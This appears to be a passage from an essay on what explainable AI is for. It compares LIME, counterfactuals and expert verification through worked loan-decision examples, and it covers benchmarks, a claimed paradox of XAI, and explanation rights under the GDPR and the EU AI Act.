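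The extended aim has a different problem. It has room for only one goal, and Buchholz doesn't specify whose. If the goal is the applicant's, the bank may have no reason of its own to pursue it. If it is the bank's, the most suitable explanation may be the one that best discourages her from complaining. Buchholz mentions in a footnote that the relation between the two sides may matter, but leaves it out of his account. In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) see a related division among researchers, between explanations oriented towards people and their values and explanations that help developers question a model. They complain that "divergent and incompatible goals" are slowing XAI down.

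Bordt and colleagues also argue that checking a bank's explanations makes them redundant. To check whether they match the model, an examiner has to be able to query it, and then she could test it for discrimination directly. This is a good reason for her to ignore the bank's explanations, but not to avoid XAI. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that her tests might resemble explanation techniques, but they care that she designs and runs the tests herself. The applicant can't query the model, so she still has to rely on what somebody tells her.

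### Is there an epistemic nucleus?

Buchholz considers the objection that epistemology is no longer essential to his account once explanations serve further goals, because one could plan backwards from those goals. He replies that XAI is "an epistemic endeavor at heart" and that an epistemic means-end relation is the "nucleus" of everything that follows. His reply predates Boge's chapter but suggests an answer to it. People may use XAI for trust, safety or recourse, but XAI always works by first changing what somebody believes, knows or understands.

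Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, show how people can have good reason to rely on a computer without any explanation. They argue that researchers are entitled to believe the results of a simulation with too many steps for anyone to check, as long as the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next one will be good too, and the customer doesn't need to know how the machine works.

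Researchers still need grounds for thinking that a simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek discuss four sources:

- Verification and validation: checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations.
- Robustness analysis: checking whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- The history of similar simulations, including failures.
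- Expert knowledge, which they consider a weak source by itself.

They illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into geographical cells. They add that researchers also need reasons to think these checks are reliable. They also say that much of their account extends to other uses of computers, and Boge applies it to machine learning.

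Suppose a bank tests a model on 10,000 past loans that it kept out of the training data. Of the borrowers the model would have approved, 97 per cent repaid. The bank gets similar results for other regions and years, and the applicants it sees now are much like the earlier ones. The bank then has good reason to rely on the model's approvals, even though nobody has explained how the model works.

The bank has still achieved an epistemic end, because it now has a justified belief that the model is reliable. So there is an epistemic nucleus, but it contains a test instead of an explanation. Having an epistemic nucleus therefore does not distinguish XAI from ordinary testing. This does not refute Buchholz, who was writing about XAI, which the bank did not use.

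Testing has limits too. The pneumonia model could have passed a test on past records, in which patients with asthma did die less often, but still have endangered those patients once the hospital relied on it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem in medicine because it may undermine two purposes: making sure that models work beyond the data on which researchers developed them, and helping doctors and machines make good decisions together. Grote examines XAI as one of three strategies, alongside establishing reliability and using interpretable models. This approach supports Krishnan's view that people should start from the purpose and compare the ways of achieving it.

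Trust is a harder case for Buchholz because XAI might increase it without informing anyone. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96 per cent accurate, and another of the same kind on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Bordt and colleagues did not test how people reacted to these explanations, but if seeing them made doctors trust the accurate classifier more, it would presumably make them trust the useless one more too. They warn that explanations can make people believe a decision was objective when it was not. They argue that an explanation gives good grounds for trust only if people can test it and the person who provides it has a lasting reason to be honest.

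The doctors' beliefs have changed, so the nucleus is present if any change in belief counts, but by that standard a glossy brochure has it too. If the nucleus requires someone to learn something about the model, the hospital has achieved its goal without it. Buchholz could say that the goal should be warranted trust, which is closer to what LIME's developers wanted and which the charts would not produce.

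If the ultimate aim in Boge's robot surgeon example is only to save lives, a misleading explanation that persuades patients to choose the robot would achieve it. If the aim is also for patients to consent, and consent requires knowing what they are agreeing to, they have to learn something true about the robot. But that could be its 2 per cent risk of death, which they would know from its record without any explanation of how it works.

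## What changes in practice if the aim is shared or not?

Researchers comparing XAI techniques, funders choosing between research programmes and judges deciding what a bank must tell an applicant all need some idea of what explanations are for. Buchholz's general aim gives them little guidance, so in practice they have to rely mostly on the topic, the stakeholder and the goal.

### One benchmark or several?

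Most machine learning benchmarks rely on known right answers, such as which photographs show wolves, but explanations usually have no agreed right answer. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complain that many researchers propose techniques without saying what they are for. They describe a typical paper in which researchers say that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or debugging. The researchers then present some mathematics and attractive pictures, and show that their technique beats its rivals on a benchmark they invented themselves. Freiesleben and König advise researchers to discard a technique if they can't think of a situation in which it would help somebody.

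A small invented benchmark shows why the purpose matters. Model B approves anyone with an income of at least 45 (in thousands of pounds), and the refused applicant earns 30. Suppose the benchmark has two tests. One asks whether the explanation gives the right decision for people who earn between 25 and 35. LIME's flat line scores 100 per cent, while the counterfactual, "an income of 45 would have been enough", says nothing about most of these people and scores 0. The other test asks whether the explanation names an income that would have been enough, and here the scores are reversed. If the test of nearby incomes has a weight of w in the total, then

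LIME's total = 100w, and the counterfactual's total = 100(1 − w)

LIME ranks first exactly when w is more than a half. Neither the model nor the techniques determine w. The applicant would want it close to 0, while a loan officer who wonders whether a small mistake in the recorded income could have changed the decision would want it close to 1.

Freiesleben and König think researchers could either give up benchmarks and assess explanations qualitatively or derive each benchmark from a purpose. If a technique is for debugging, researchers should study whether it helps developers debug. If it is for recourse, they should test whether people can use the options it gives them. If it is for estimating some property of the process that produced the data, they can run a simulation in which they know the true value, which requires no human subjects.

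Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a single universal benchmark. They suggest treating automated scores as hypotheses about what helps people with a particular task. For example, researchers often give explanations higher scores for mentioning fewer features. Under this proposal, they would first have to check that people who see short explanations do the task better.

One technique may need several benchmarks. Wachter and colleagues proposed using counterfactuals to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one (recourse). Freiesleben and König point out that these purposes conflict. "You would have got the loan if you had been ten years older" is useless as advice, but it may be a good reason to contest the decision. A benchmark for recourse should therefore penalise this counterfactual, while one for contesting decisions should reward it.

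Serving the same general aim isn't enough for researchers to rank LIME and counterfactuals on one scale. Researchers also don't need a shared aim to compare techniques fairly. Ribeiro and colleagues could compare LIME with a word-removal technique because people used both for the same task, choosing the better of two classifiers.

Few practitioners seem to choose techniques this way. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 52.9 per cent of respondents had chosen a technique because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1 per cent because it was popular. Only 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research behind it. The respondents named 16 feature attribution techniques.

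Moshkovitz and colleagues also claim that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". Their survey supports this only in part. While 38.2 per cent of respondents had trouble integrating explanations into their work, 44.1 per cent said explanations had helped significantly and another 32.4 per cent said moderately. The researchers warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners sometimes like explanations they have misunderstood. It would be better to measure whether explanations improved people's decisions, since people might call an explanation helpful in a survey even when it didn't. In one of the paper's examples, a map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but doesn't help her decide what to do next.

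### Reform XAI or replace it?

To reform XAI, Freiesleben and König ask researchers to start from a purpose, state what they are explaining and what they are using to explain it, and tell readers how to interpret the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritise definitions and evaluation over new techniques, but not to stop developing techniques. They praise work on counterfactuals for its precise objective, and criticise LIME because nobody has specified what its choice of neighbourhood is supposed to mean. Trial and error may lead to better foundations in deep learning, but they doubt it will in XAI, which has no sign of progress as clear as the improving predictions that deep learning researchers could see.

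Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think that reform could make things worse. They criticise post hoc explanation of complex models, such as deep neural networks, for end users. They take its main objective, giving users an appropriate level of trust, from a 2016 programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. They would replace such explanations with verification by experts, who would test a system's outputs, certify it and keep records of its accuracy. Everyone else would rely on the experts. They compare this to the use of paracetamol, which people have taken safely for more than a century although nobody fully understands how it works.

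Some argue that XAI faces a paradox. Let M₁ be the opaque model, M₂ the simpler model meant to explain it, and P the set of simpler models that do not match M₁ both completely and faithfully.

1. If M₂ is not in P, it matches M₁ completely and faithfully. M₁ is then readable, so it did not need XAI.
2. If M₂ is in P, the relation between M₂ and M₁ is still opaque, so a third model, M₃, has to explain it.
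3. If M₃ is not in P, it makes everything readable, and XAI is again unnecessary. If M₃ is in P, it needs a fourth model, and so on for ever.

On this argument, XAI either makes itself superfluous or never finishes.

The weakest step is the claim in line 2 that an incomplete explanation needs another explanation. A walker whose map leaves out most of the landscape needs to know what it leaves out and how accurate the rest is, but she doesn't need a second map to explain the first. Similarly, anyone who can query Model B can measure how far a fitted line is from the model's output.

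The definition of P also groups false explanations with incomplete ones. "An income of 45 would have been enough" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is true, and the search has checked it by querying the model. A third model would not make the applicant any more certain of it. Freiesleben and König similarly argue that any simple explanation of a complicated model must leave something out, so people need several techniques. They concede that small changes to a model can make an explanation misleading, so users may need several kinds of evidence before drawing a conclusion.

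Line 1 describes XAI succeeding, so it isn't a paradox. Suppose an opaque network turns out to follow Model B's rule exactly. The bank no longer needs XAI for that network, but only because somebody used XAI to find the rule. Afroogh and colleagues exclude this case by definition, since they count something as XAI only if the second model is unfaithful or nobody knows whether it is faithful.

Their practical worry, that faithfulness trades off against simplicity, is more serious. An explanation detailed enough to describe a large network faithfully may overwhelm a user, while one simple enough to follow may give her a false sense of understanding. The trade-off is worst for someone who wants to understand the whole network, and much milder for someone with a narrow question, such as what income would have been enough.

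Afroogh and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on a system whether or not it was right. In another experiment, placebo explanations with no useful information produced about as much trust as real ones. They mention a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased system that gave explanations. That figure combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop, though they evidently didn't prevent it.

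The implications of these experiments for research policy depend on the aim of XAI. If XAI exists to give users an appropriate level of trust, as Afroogh and colleagues assume, failing to do so counts against the whole field. If Buchholz is right that trust is only one possible goal, the experiments are a reason to stop using certain explanations to increase trust, but not to stop using LIME for debugging.

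Afroogh and colleagues accept much of this in practice. They would keep the tools that developers use to analyse models, under the name "model-centered interpretability". The remaining disagreement is mostly about explanations for people outside the laboratory, and verification doesn't meet all their needs. For example, a certificate that the bank's model is accurate would not have helped Anne discover the swapped digits in her loan application, but a counterfactual could have.

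### What the law requires

Buchholz complained that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and draft AI Act required transparency without specifying what it should help people know or understand. The complaint was fair at the time. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, which could mean almost anything from a brief summary to the source code.

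The courts have since made it more specific. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how her score was produced. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

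A court-appointed expert thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. For Model B, the intervals would have revealed the threshold of 45.

The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she can express her point of view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company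 used. A company that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The judgment therefore specifies a topic, a stakeholder and a goal. The stakeholder is the person the decision is about (the "data subject" in the GDPR, and a "decision-subject" in Tomsett and colleagues' terms). The goal is to contest the decision, not to get a better one next time. A counterfactual that mentions age can serve this goal, even though it is useless for recourse because people cannot change their age.

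Article 86 of the final AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, which was not in the European Commission's original draft. It applies when a company bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right still applies when a loan officer makes the final decision using the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

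The date she can start using it is less clear. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains most of those duties, but it depends on that chapter's rules about which systems are high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that the applicant has to wait until December 2027.

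| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Stakeholder | the person the decision is about | the person the decision affects |
| Goal | to express her view and contest the decision | to exercise her rights |
| LIME's weights alone | doubtful: a fitted line may differ from what the model did | no: they leave out the system's role |
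| One counterfactual alone | doubtful: it may leave out some of the data used | no: it leaves out the system's role |

The last two rows are judgements about how the rules apply, since neither text names a technique. For Model B, LIME's weights of zero would suggest that income had nothing to do with the refusal, so they would hardly describe the principles actually applied. The counterfactual is true and easy to understand, but under Model A it gives only an income of 45, so the applicant learns nothing about her debts from it. A bank could improve on the counterfactual by listing all the data it used and giving one for each item. To satisfy Article 86, the bank would also have to say whether the loan officer followed the score or only consulted it.

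Neither text fully specifies an epistemic end, because applicants differ in what they can understand. But both are now specific enough to exclude some explanations, unlike the rules Buchholz criticised.

### One refusal and three people

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses loans without human review. Nobody at the bank can read the network, but it happens to behave like this extension of Model A:

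log-odds = 0.2 × (income − 45) − 0.5 × (debt − 10) + 0.3 × (age − 30)

It approves scores of zero or above. The applicant is 30 years old, with an income of 30 and debts of 10, so her score is −3. She wants to contest the refusal, the bank's auditor wants to know whether the network disadvantages young people, and the developer wants to fix it if it does.

| Person | What they need to learn | Suitable first choice | How to tell whether it worked |
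|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | which data led to the refusal, and what would have changed it | one counterfactual for each item of data | she can spot an error or state an objection |
| Auditor | how often age changes a decision | the same change of age for many applicants | it reveals a fault planted in a test model |
| Developer | what the network relies on | LIME on many applications | developers find and repair planted faults sooner |

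**The applicant** should get a letter that lists the income, debts and age the bank has for her. It should say that she would have got the loan with an income of 45, with debts of 4, or at the age of 40. The first two figures let her check the bank's data and argue about its standards, and the third gives her grounds to ask whether her age should count. LIME's weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3 are correct, but she would also need her score to work out these figures from them. If she later asks how to get a loan, the bank should leave out age and warn her about any side effects of changing her income or debts.

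**The auditor** could miss the problem completely by relying on the nearest counterfactual for each refused applicant. Suppose the search measures distance in median absolute deviations, as it did for Model A, and the median absolute deviation of age is 6 years. For this applicant, the distances are still 1.5 for income and 2 for debt, and the distance for age is 10/6 = 1.67, so the search returns the change in income. The network's log-odds are linear, so the ranking is the same for everyone it refuses, and none of these counterfactuals would mention age.

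LIME would do better as a first check, because it gives age a weight of 0.3 for every applicant. It uses random samples, so the auditor should run it several times. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest giving robustness priority in regulatory audits. But the weight doesn't show how many decisions depend on age. To find out, the auditor can add ten years to every refused applicant's age and leave everything else the same, which raises each score by 3. If 240 of the 1,000 applicants scored between −3 and 0, the network would have approved those 240 had they been ten years older.

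**The developer** needs quick results because she will retrain the network many times, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mention computational efficiency as a priority for interactive debugging. LIME shows her that the network relies on age, but not that young people repay less often. Haufe and colleagues demonstrated that a feature can get a weight without being informative about the outcome, so she also has to look at the repayment records.

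Suppose she removes age from the data and trains the network again. LIME now gives a large weight to the length of an applicant's credit history, which the old network had ignored. Older people tend to have longer histories, so the network may still disadvantage the young. The auditor's test no longer detects this, because changing the age on an application has no effect on a network that doesn't receive age as an input. The auditor has to compare approval rates for younger and older applicants with similar finances instead, as the regulator did for women and men.
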